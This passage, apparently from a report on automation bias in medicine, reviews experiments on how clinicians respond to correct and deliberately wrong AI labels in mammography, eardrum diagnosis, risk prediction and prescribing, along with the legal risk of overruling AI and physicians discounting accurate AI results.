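In the first experiment, about two-thirds of the patients with a high label recovered, but only about half of those with a low label did. The high group recovered more often only because the physician had given more of them the drug. A physician who kept a rough tally by label would have wrongly concluded that the AI was right. To see that the label was worthless, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate of 70%.

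Counting recoveries by label would have shown that the AI was wrong in the second experiment, since 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group. But twice as many patients took the drug and recovered in the high-label group as in the other group (16 against 8). Vinas and colleagues point out that people tend to overrate a treatment when both treatment and recovery are common, which is called a causal illusion. To avoid this error, physicians would also have to count the patients who recovered without the drug, but there were few of these in the high-label group because physicians had left so few patients untreated.

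The ratings suggest that many physicians didn't do this. For patients with a high label, the average rating was close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Some physicians may have taken "effective" to mean the share of treated patients who recover, which would make the first experiment's average of 69.5 reasonable. But that interpretation would not explain why they rated the drug about 20 points lower for patients with a low label, who recovered just as often when treated.

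In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more of the patients with a low label also rated the drug higher for those patients. Trying the drug may have changed their minds about the label. But the correlation was stronger in the second experiment (0.57 against 0.40), where the drug did nothing, so trying it may have created a false belief that it worked. Physicians who already believed in the drug may also have given it more often.

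Vinas and colleagues are too strict about the first experiment when they think the recovery data should have warned physicians that something was wrong with the AI. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance can easily produce a gap of up to 28 percentage points between the recovery rates. A physician who initially trusted the AI and counted perfectly could still reasonably have believed in a difference of 10 or 20 points. The belief that the drug worked in the second experiment is much harder to defend. Each physician saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients recover at the same rate. Chance could have hidden an effect of about 23 points, but the average rating across the two groups was 57.

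Vinas and colleagues accept that many of the physicians, who weren't told how accurate the AI was, probably assumed someone had validated it, as they would with a tool at work. They also acknowledge that deferring to it may have been sensible when the disease was unknown and the physicians had no other information. Physicians may also follow any official-looking category, whether or not it comes from an AI. In an earlier version of the experiment, the same researchers tested members of the public without presenting the labels as the work of an AI, and found the same pattern.

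### Wrong categories on mammograms

The usual reference point for this research is the experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of what they were told was an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category and the average experience of each group, which comes from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

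| Radiologists | Average experience | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are very large, but the set-up encouraged trust because the first 10 suggestions were all correct. After seeing that, someone with no prior opinion of the tool should expect it to be right about 92% of the time (11 in 12, by the standard formula). On the remaining mammograms, it was right only 70% of the time. A real tool can also get worse after a good start, as the red alerts in Wigan did, but it would rarely get worse this fast.

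The high error rate makes the results hard to apply to a working hospital, and it could have affected them in either direction. More errors give radiologists more chances to become suspicious. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, worried about this and kept their error rate to 27%. They had 92 radiologists, about two-thirds of them from Iran, rate both breasts on 15 mammograms. Of the 30 AI suggestions, six were off by one BI-RADS category and two were off by two. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong, very close to the earlier result. The two studies are not fully independent, since Dratsch worked on both.

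Even with so many planted errors, the AI was probably right more often than many of the radiologists. If the rates in the table above apply to the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right, the moderately experienced got about 64%, and both groups would have done better by copying the AI every time. In the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists were right 64% of the time overall and the AI 73%. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were wrong in 70% of cases.

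A radiologist who notices a disagreement still has to work out whether they or the AI tool is wrong. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, argue that any tool that outperforms physicians creates this problem, because it must sometimes contradict them to outperform them. In their view, physicians do not know how to use a prediction that conflicts with their own judgement, even when it would lead them to the right answer.

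### How much of the fall the AI caused

Neither of these mammography experiments compared radiologists' answers after a wrong suggestion with their answers on the same images without AI. In the second experiment, radiologists could leave the suggestion hidden, and they were right 61% of the time when they did. But they chose which cases to read that way, and many of those were clearly normal or clearly abnormal. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read.

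In the Swedish eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues, participants using the fictitious AI were right on 83% of the photographs with a correct suggestion and 25% of those with a wrong one. This gap of 58 percentage points is about as large as those in the mammography studies. Without AI, however, the same participants were right on 67% of the first set and 41% of the second, so 26 points of the gap were present without any suggestions. The wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 16 points, from 41% to 25%. Dratsch's figures could include a similar baseline difference.

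From the beginning, participants had some sense that the three photographs with wrong suggestions were difficult. Their average confidence was 3.2 on a scale of 1 to 6, compared with 4.0 for the other photographs. After they saw the wrong suggestions, far fewer of their answers were right, but their average confidence was still 3.2.

Two other studies with a baseline found falls of different sizes:

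| Task | Right without AI | Right with wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Three eardrum photographs with a wrong suggestion | 41% | 25% |
| Mammograms with a cancer the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Patients with respiratory failure, biased AI | 73% | about 62% |

The second row comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), which used real rather than invented errors from a commercial AI. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI marked suspicious areas on the images, so the absence of a mark worked much like a low label. Taib and colleagues included many cases that the AI had got wrong, among them 14 cancers it had missed. The readers missed many more of these 14 cancers with the AI than without it.

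On the cancers the AI missed, readers also made fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), with 0.44 per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This fits the explanation from the prescribing experiment, that people check less when a machine seems to be checking for them. But the change is small compared with the 32-point loss in sensitivity, and readers can also look straight at a cancer and dismiss it because the AI has not marked it.

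The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI but only two with it. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers may be able to dismiss false alarms, and that makers should put more effort into avoiding misses. Alternatively, readers may have been more reluctant to call anything suspicious when reading with AI, which would make them miss more cancers and clear more normal breasts. All ten read without AI first, so the order of the two rounds could have contributed to this.

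### Whether clinicians could check the label

The third row of the table comes from the experiment that gave clinicians the most information to check the AI against. In this 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two of the cases came without AI, and clinicians' accuracy on those was the 73% baseline.

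For other cases, the clinicians saw the AI's rating of how likely each diagnosis was. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while models with a built-in bias lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model gave a high likelihood of heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial registration on Syfrah. Another was trained to estimate age from X-rays, but clinicians were shown its output as a prediction of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan.

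A clinician could in principle discover the rule behind these errors, for example by noticing that the AI diagnoses heart failure in every obese patient. The participants had little chance of doing so because each saw only a few biased cases. Many weren't looking for a rule either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% did not know that an AI could be systematically biased for certain groups of patients. Participants could still have checked each case against the rest of the record. The fall in accuracy means that they often either did not check or gave the AI more weight than the record.

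Wrong labels may lower performance less when clinicians have more information to check them against. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had a full clinical picture and lost 11 points. The readers in Taib's study had to find a cancer on the image with nothing to point them to it, and lost 32 points. Hedman's participants saw a single photograph for 30 seconds and lost 16 points. They could not test whether the eardrum moved, which is how a doctor would normally confirm fluid behind it. But the tasks, clinicians and AI outputs all differed, so this comparison is weak evidence. Having good evidence also doesn't guarantee that people will correct the error, since many students in the prescribing experiment looked up a harmful medicine and still prescribed it.

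In mammography and ear examinations, clinicians check the AI's output by making the same judgement themselves. A junior doctor who cannot tell a healthy eardrum from one with fluid behind it has no other way to find out that the AI is wrong, so experience should help clinicians catch its errors.

### Whether experience protected them

Dratsch's results suggest that experience helps a good deal. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. They were also much less likely to follow suggestions that were too high. But the radiologists did no readings without AI, so the experienced ones may have resisted the AI better, or they may just have been better at reading those 12 mammograms.

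Hedman and colleagues' results make it possible to separate the two. On the three photographs with wrong suggestions, accuracy by experience was:

| Participants | Without AI | With wrong AI suggestion | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Doctors, up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Doctors, 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| Doctors, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

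The most experienced doctors were the most accurate when given wrong suggestions because they had been the most accurate beforehand. Their accuracy fell by at least as much as anyone else's, so Hedman and colleagues' claim that these doctors "were not misled" is misleading. The published ratios imply that they gave up about 47% of their right answers after a wrong suggestion, compared with about 58% for students, but they had started with more right answers.

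When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, the most experienced doctors changed to the right answer more often than students did, about 60% of the time compared with about 48%. Students were also misled more often when the AI was wrong. Both results are what one would expect, since students are less able to judge an eardrum and therefore less able to judge the AI. However, the most experienced group had only 34 doctors, and the results for wrong suggestions are based on three photographs.

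In the other studies, experience made less difference than in Dratsch's. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less mammography experience, though more than half of their participants read fewer than 10 mammograms a week. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed far more cancers when the AI missed them too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in Milan in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. When the recommendation appeared first, the two least experienced radiologists followed the altered advice in 41.7% of cases and the two most experienced in 30.0%, a difference of seven cases.

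Vinas and colleagues tested the effect of medical qualification rather than years in practice, and found that physicians made the same errors as the public. Medical training may have helped little because the task used an invented disease and gave no clinical details. The team suggests that physicians with research training might do better, because they are more used to testing a hypothesis against patients' outcomes, but nobody has tried this experiment with such physicians.

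Overall, experienced clinicians are more likely to reach the right answer, mainly because they know more about the case. There is little evidence that wrong labels mislead them less. Experience probably won't protect them much on tasks where it doesn't improve their own judgement, which may include predicting a patient's kidney function in five years.

### Why one patient cannot show that a risk label is wrong

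In the diagnostic experiments, the correct answers were known because a panel had agreed on what each eardrum showed and follow-up had established which women had cancer. A risk label is harder to judge because one patient's outcome can't show whether it was right. If a patient with a high KidneyIntelX label has had no decline in kidney function after five years, the label may still have been correct, since 39% of patients with a high label in the test's validation cohort did not decline.

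By Bayes' rule, one patient who is labelled high risk but does not decline should only slightly lower a doctor's trust in the label. A doctor might be 90% sure that the high label means a 61% chance of decline, as its makers found, and 10% sure that the label is worthless and these patients decline at the average rate of 23%. A patient who does not decline is about twice as likely if the label is worthless (77% against 39%). The doctor's confidence in the label should therefore fall from 90% to 82%, so even a careful doctor would go on trusting it.

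If a high label were worthless, a doctor starting from there would need to follow about 15 patients who got one, on average, to become 90% sure of that. Since 17% of patients in the cohort got a high label, that means testing almost 90 patients and waiting five years. Smaller errors take far longer to find. If the true rate of decline were 45% instead of 61%, the doctor would need about 84 patients with a high label, or about 500 tested patients. Few doctors will ever see that many, and even fewer will record how many of them declined.

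Ward scores give faster feedback because they predict events only hours away, but their errors are still hard to notice. By a similar calculation, a nurse in Wigan would need to see about 50 red alerts to be confident that only 39% of them were right, rather than 60%. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose risk estimates had become inaccurate in routine use without anyone noticing. Clinicians can see at the bedside when a label obviously contradicts a patient's condition, but they need the records of many patients to see that risk estimates are too high in general.

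Treatment makes the feedback even less reliable. Suppose a high-risk label leads a doctor to start a drug that halves the risk of decline, from 61% to about 30%. The doctor's patients with this label will then do almost as well as the average patient, and a correct label will look like a false alarm. Now suppose the label is wrong and the patient's real risk is only 10%. The doctor starts the same drug and the patient stays well, so the drug appears to have worked and the label appears to have been correct. Vinas and colleagues put physicians in this situation, though with the advantages of learning the result immediately and seeing 60 patients in one sitting.

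In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a line in a log every time they disagree with the AI, so that after a year they can see where the tool fails. This works in breast imaging because a biopsy or a later scan usually shows which of the two was right. After a year, a similar log for a test of five-year kidney risk would show how often the doctor and the test disagreed, but hardly anything about which to believe.

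The diagnostic experiments apply most directly to risk labels that are wrong for a reason the clinician can see at the time, such as a mistyped breathing rate or a laboratory result from another patient. They suggest that clinicians will often fail to check for such errors or will accept the label. They are much less informative about labels that are too high or too low for a whole group of patients.

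The size of the effect may not carry over to risk labels either. In a diagnostic experiment, the AI and the doctor answer the same question, so a doctor who accepts a wrong answer makes the same error. With a risk label, the doctor still has to decide what to do, and other facts about the patient affect that decision. The experiment by Vinas and colleagues is the closest match, because its labels were predictions and it measured treatment. The labels changed treatment by 34 and 42 percentage points, but the physicians had no other facts about their patients. In practice, a wrong risk label would probably affect a single decision less, and the mistake would take much longer to discover.

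## Why high, moderate and low labels work differently

A high label gives clinicians a reason to act, such as by referring a patient or starting a drug, while a low label gives them a reason to leave things as they are. Clinicians who trust a mistaken high label therefore tend to make commission errors, and those who trust a mistaken low label tend to make omission errors. A moderate label often doesn't change the decision, partly because it usually contains the least information.

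Breast screening shows how unevenly the labels can change the odds of cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports how many cancers radiologists found among women with each label. The table covers women without earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. Radiologists found about 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations in this group overall, and the last column shows how much each label changes the odds from that baseline.

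| Label | Share of examinations | Cancers found per 1,000 | Effect on the odds of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.9% | 0.6 | Divided by about 13 |
| Intermediate | 33.0% | 10.4 | Multiplied by about 1.3 |
| Elevated | 3.1% | 136.0 | Multiplied by about 19 |

An elevated label raises a woman's chance of having cancer from under 1% to almost 14%, so most women who get one do not have cancer. The low label is nearly as informative in the other direction. The intermediate label, which a third of the examinations got, hardly changes the estimate. The kidney test KidneyIntelX has the same pattern, since kidney function declined about as often in patients labelled intermediate as in its whole validation cohort.

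Labels from a single tool can also rest on different predictions. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a tool for American emergency departments that recommends an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Levels 1 and 2 depend on the predicted risk of death, intensive care or emergency surgery, while levels 3 to 5 depend on the predicted chance of admission to hospital. A nurse who assumed that level 4 meant a lower risk of death than level 3 would be misreading the labels, because the difference between those levels reflects the chance of admission.

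### Advice to treat and advice not to treat

In a survey by researchers at Stanford University, physicians were about three times as likely to accept an AI's advice to treat as its advice not to treat. The 420 respondents, all American specialists in family or internal medicine, read about a patient called Jess and an imaginary AI tool called MedAssist. Some had to decide whether to prescribe an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, and others whether to refer Jess for a formal ADHD assessment. The survey software used a weighted random draw to choose whether MedAssist recommended for or against the prescription or referral.

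Ryan and colleagues (2025) found that 66.7% of physicians who initially decided against treatment switched when the AI recommended it, while 21.55% of those who initially favoured treatment switched when the AI advised against it. The AI in this study gave recommendations, not risk labels. In the crisis hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, clinicians followed recommendations more than flags, so a high label without advice would probably have led fewer physicians to switch.

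The asymmetry looks like a bias towards action, but it could also arise if physicians reasonably think that missing a case is much worse than treating someone needlessly. Suppose they consider a miss nine times as bad, and so treat whenever they put the chance that Jess needs treatment above 10%. Suppose also that their estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and that the AI's advice justifies multiplying or dividing the odds by four. Contrary advice should then change the decisions of 73% of the physicians who were against treatment (those with estimates between 2.7% and 10%), but only 23% of those who favoured it (those with estimates between 10% and 31%).

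These assumptions are invented, and the result depends heavily on the threshold. At 30%, the two shares would be 68% and 47%, and at 50% they would both be 60%. A threshold of 10% seems plausible for a referral but rather low for an antidepressant. The researchers would have needed the physicians' probability estimates and the AI's accuracy to tell whether the physicians were biased.

Only about 27% of the physicians who opposed treatment and then saw advice to treat said the AI had changed their decision, so at least three in five of those who switched did not credit the AI. Some may have reconsidered the case for other reasons, as people in the eardrum study did even when the AI agreed with them. Others may not have noticed the AI's influence or wanted to admit it. If so, hospitals that ask clinicians whether a label affected them will underestimate its effect.

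How physicians respond also seems to depend on the action they are considering. In a second analysis of the survey, *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who considered prescribing with those who considered a referral. The prescribing group trusted MedAssist less to give consistent recommendations to all patients (by 0.21 points on a five-point scale), was less convinced that its benefits outweighed its risks (by 0.18 points), and relied more on its own examination (by 0.15 points). Kim and colleagues attribute this to the greater risk of prescribing. That makes sense, since a needless drug can have side effects, while a specialist who finds nothing wrong can reverse a needless referral.

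But the evidence for this is weak. The differences are small, and Kim and colleagues found them in exploratory comparisons of many questions, where a few apparent effects are likely to appear by chance. Their main comparisons showed no effect of the type of decision on physicians' confidence or on how much they thought the AI improved care. The two scenarios also involved different conditions, so physicians may have thought an AI more useful for ADHD than for deciding on an antidepressant. A high KidneyIntelX label did raise the odds of referral more than the odds of prescribing, which fits the same explanation, but the recommendations beside that label could also explain this.

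Kim and colleagues also found that telling physicians more about the AI made no clear difference to any of these answers. Physicians who had used AI before, or knew a good deal about it, were more inclined to agree that its result had contributed to their decision. The physicians answered between May 2023 and January 2024, when few had used AI at work, and attitudes may have changed a good deal since. The answers come from about 4% of the 10,000 physicians the researchers sampled.

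### The legal risk of overruling a label

Fear of a lawsuit could make clinicians reluctant to overrule a high label in particular, because if the patient then comes to harm, the record contains a warning that they saw and rejected. If they act on the label and the patient turns out to be fine, there is often little harm to sue over.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2026) tested how a jury might see such a case. They asked 282 people to imagine a lawsuit about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous for someone with a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

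Half of the mock jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, and 74.7% of them (106 of 142) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan first without the AI and then with it, and 52.9% of them (74 of 140) thought the same. The radiologist made the same mistake and overruled the same AI flag in both versions, so the jurors seem to have given credit for reading the scan without the AI first.

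This gives some support to McLaughlin and Spiess's theory that people act as if a mistake carries a larger penalty when they made it against the algorithm's advice. But the experiment does not measure that extra penalty, because no group of jurors judged a radiologist who missed the bleed without AI. The experiment also tested only a correct flag. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also missed the abnormality.

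Whether following an AI protects clinicians legally may depend on what doctors normally do. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. Her doctor had consulted the hospital's AI and then given either the standard dose or a non-standard one. The participants were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The researchers included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American cases often go to a jury. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

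| Dose given | AI's recommendation | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In all three groups, the doctor who departed from standard care against the AI's advice got the lowest rating. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, participants thought it was about equally reasonable to accept or reject the advice. A clinician who ignores a high label may be in a similar position to the lowest-rated doctor if the hospital's response protocol makes action the standard.

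The last two rows suggest that an AI recommendation can also give doctors some legal protection when they depart from standard care. American adults and German physicians thought the non-standard dose more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, although German adults showed no clear difference. A low label might also protect, for example, a doctor who withholds a kidney drug that guidelines recommend. That is an extrapolation from an experiment about doses, and neither study tested whether legal risk changes clinicians' decisions.

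### Whether low labels make clinicians look less closely

A low label could cause omission errors by making clinicians look less carefully, so that they never notice a finding, even if the label wouldn't change their minds about one they had noticed. The best evidence on this comes from breast screening, where radiologists read large numbers of images and most women are healthy.

The PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Some of the team work for Vara, which makes the AI. The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. It marked 1.5% as highly suspicious, but showed this warning, called the safety net, only after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The remaining examinations got no label. Radiologists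 chose for each examination whether to use the viewer with AI, and every examination had two readers.

With the AI viewer, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those without a label and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. Radiologists may have relaxed when they saw the normal tag, but normal examinations are also quicker to read. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times without AI, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the tag.

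The outcomes of the normal-tagged examinations are more informative. The AI assessed every examination, including those in the control group, in which neither radiologist submitted the report through the AI viewer. The percentages and rates below come from the published counts.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
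| Woman recalled for more tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists found 20 cancers among the normal-tagged examinations in the AI group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36. The tag may have led them to miss some, but chance could just about explain a gap this large. Examinations were also not randomly assigned to the groups. Each counted towards the group whose viewer the radiologists used to submit the report, and the AI viewer lacked some features that help with suspicious cases. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a normal-tagged examination could have switched to the control viewer, and any cancer would then have counted for the control group.

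Radiologists sent normal-tagged examinations to a consensus conference just as often in the AI group as in the control group, and recalled slightly more of the women. If the tag had made them less vigilant, they should have flagged fewer examinations as suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce needless recalls by exploiting automation bias, but these raw figures show no such reduction. They could still hide an effect, because in more than half of the AI group only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer.

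The safety net had a much clearer influence than the normal tags, which had no visible effect on how often radiologists raised a suspicion. Radiologists saw its warning for 2,233 examinations they had just judged unsuspicious, and changed their assessment for 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. This difference resembles the asymmetry in the Stanford survey, but the two signals also come from separate models, and radiologists saw the normal tag before they read the images and the warning only afterwards.

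Even if the tag accounts for all 16 of the missing cancers, the AI would have helped radiologists find far more cancers than it caused them to miss. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists with AI found 17.6% more cancers per 1,000 women. They also calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. This calculation does not count cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which would come to light only in later years.

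MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, has followed women long enough to count some of those. It used the AI's risk score to decide how many radiologists would read each examination. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

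The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings after a clear result. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that, among 105,915 women, there were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. This is strong evidence that women were not worse off overall when AI halved the number of readers for most examinations. But radiologists could have missed more cancers among low-scoring women and offset this by finding more among high-scoring ones. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team was still comparing performance at low and high scores.

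More careful reading would still have missed some cancers with low labels. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a review of 46 interval cancers, of which 19 had low AI scores. Radiologists who knew about the cancers re-examined the earlier images and still classified them as normal in 12 of those 19 cases, so a closer look might have caught the other seven. Radiologists do find some cancers with low scores at screening, including 26 of the 949 found in one Norwegian county, according to *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*.

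### Less searching and missed cancers

Eye-tracking studies give more direct evidence that AI changes where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on areas with cancer. They also distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better, so looking at less of the image did not make their readings worse on average.

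It could still do harm when the AI misses the cancer, as happened in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that readers' eye movements in that experiment changed only when the AI was wrong. If readers relax whenever they see no mark, their eye movements should also have changed when the AI was right to leave an image unmarked. But only six of the 60 cases were healthy breasts that the AI had correctly left unmarked, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

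Hall advises radiologists not to treat a missing mark as a negative result and to examine unmarked images as thoroughly as any others. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles compared an AI's labels with the outcomes of more than 31,000 examinations and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They think radiologists can probably trust low-risk results if women have a mammogram every year, according to *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025).

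How closely a radiologist looks at a low-risk image should depend on how often the label is wrong. At 0.6 cancers per 1,000, a radiologist would read almost 1,700 low-risk examinations to find one cancer. Spending somewhat less time on these and more on the others is justified reliance, particularly if the woman will be screened again in a year. Glancing at them so briefly that obvious cancers go unnoticed would be automation bias. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many missed cancers, so their results show what can happen when the AI misses one, but not how often that would happen in a screening clinic.

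On a hospital ward, the absence of an alert can be far less reassuring. If the published rates for Stanford Hospital's Epic alerts apply to whole hospital stays, 80 of 1,000 patients would set off an alert, and 16 of those 80 would deteriorate. Another 64 of the 920 patients without an alert would also deteriorate. The average risk would therefore be 8% for all patients and 7% for those without an alert. A nurse who relaxed because there was no alert would be making the mistake that Edelson and colleagues warn about, but no one seems to have measured how often nurses do this.

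### The moderate label

Designers have given the moderate label different meanings. In MASAI, one radiologist read the mammograms of women with intermediate scores, the same as for women with low scores. In PRAIM, the middle group got no label. But clinicians are supposed to do extra checks after an intermediate KidneyIntelX result or an amber alert in Wigan.

For many patients, a moderate label gives a doctor almost no reason to change course. The counts that Datar and colleagues published for the KidneyIntelX validation cohort make it possible to work out how patients with an intermediate label fared within each standard risk group:

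| Standard risk group | Decline among all patients | Decline with an intermediate label |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately increased | 18% | 21% (21 of 101) |
| High | 26% | 24% (12 of 51) |
| Very high | 40% | 20% (4 of 20) |

A moderate label leaves the risk nearly unchanged in the first two rows but halves it in the last, so it can be good news for a patient whose other results look bad. The last row has only 20 patients, but a moderate label generally makes both extremes of risk less likely, so it should matter most to doctors who expected a high or low label.

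Few studies have tested what clinicians do with a moderate label. The two kidney-test surveys found conflicting results on whether it changes decisions. In the nephrologist survey, mid-range predictions made no clear difference, but they were shown as percentages rather than labels.

Over-reacting to moderate labels could do a lot of harm because these labels are common. In the Los Angeles study, radiologists working without AI recalled 7.2% of women after a standard digital mammogram. The AI labelled 14% of those examinations elevated and 27.7% intermediate, according to AuntMinnie. Recalling everyone with either label would have raised the recall rate to 41.8%. In Hall's 2025 report, the researchers warned that automation bias could lead to many needless recalls even if radiologists were selective about the intermediate group. The study did not test this prediction, because none of its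 radiologists saw the labels.

Clinicians could also do too little. Most patients whom the high KidneyIntelX label misses are in the middle group, and whether they get treatment depends on how doctors understand "intermediate". No published experiment appears to have given clinicians a moderate label for patients who should have been labelled high risk.

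## When clinicians ignore or discount the label

Clinicians often give an accurate AI output less weight than it deserves, and sometimes they never look at it. Both are forms of discounting, but they have different causes. Only the first, in which a physician reads the label and doubts it, involves a judgement about the tool.

### An AI prediction and a urine test of equal accuracy

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. Each physician read six descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and said whether they would prescribe an antibiotic. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again.

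Some physicians, chosen at random, received a result from a urine dipstick, a familiar test strip that detects signs of white blood cells. The others received a result from an imaginary AI tool that used the patient's medical history and dipstick result to predict what a laboratory culture would find. Both groups read that the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. By Bayes' rule, a positive result therefore doubles the odds of infection and a negative one divides them by three, whatever its source.

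The dipstick changed physicians' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points and the AI by 10.9, or 41% less. Much of the gap came from physicians who hardly responded. In the AI group, 34% of physicians changed their estimates by less than three points for most of their patients, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

The table shows what the average responses would mean for a physician who initially put the chance of infection at 50%.

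| Result | Bayes' rule | Response to dipstick | Response to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians responded to a positive AI result nearly as much as they should have, but far too little to a negative one. Discounting negative results led to extra treatment. After a negative result, physicians in the AI group were 15 percentage points less likely than those in the dipstick group to drop a planned antibiotic. They also prescribed 31% more antibiotics after these results, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Prescribing after a positive result did not clearly differ between the groups.

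Huang and colleagues think that training explains the uneven response. Medical students learn that a negative result on a sensitive test helps to rule out a disease, and Danish physicians know this rule for the dipstick. They had no such rule for the AI, and didn't learn one from reading its sensitivity and specificity. Huang and colleagues reject another possible explanation, fear of missing an infection, because physicians' estimates shifted about equally, in log odds, after positive and negative AI results, whereas fear should have made them respond less to the negative ones. But a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one, so cautious physicians could have discounted it and still shifted their estimates equally by coincidence. A better test of the training explanation would be to teach the rule to half of the physicians.

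The physicians who barely responded to the AI tended to write that they didn't trust it or couldn't see how it worked. Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it. None mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Denmark compensates injured patients without blaming individual doctors. The two groups had similar records of antibiotic prescribing, but physicians who used the AI tended to work in clinics with more email and video consultations.

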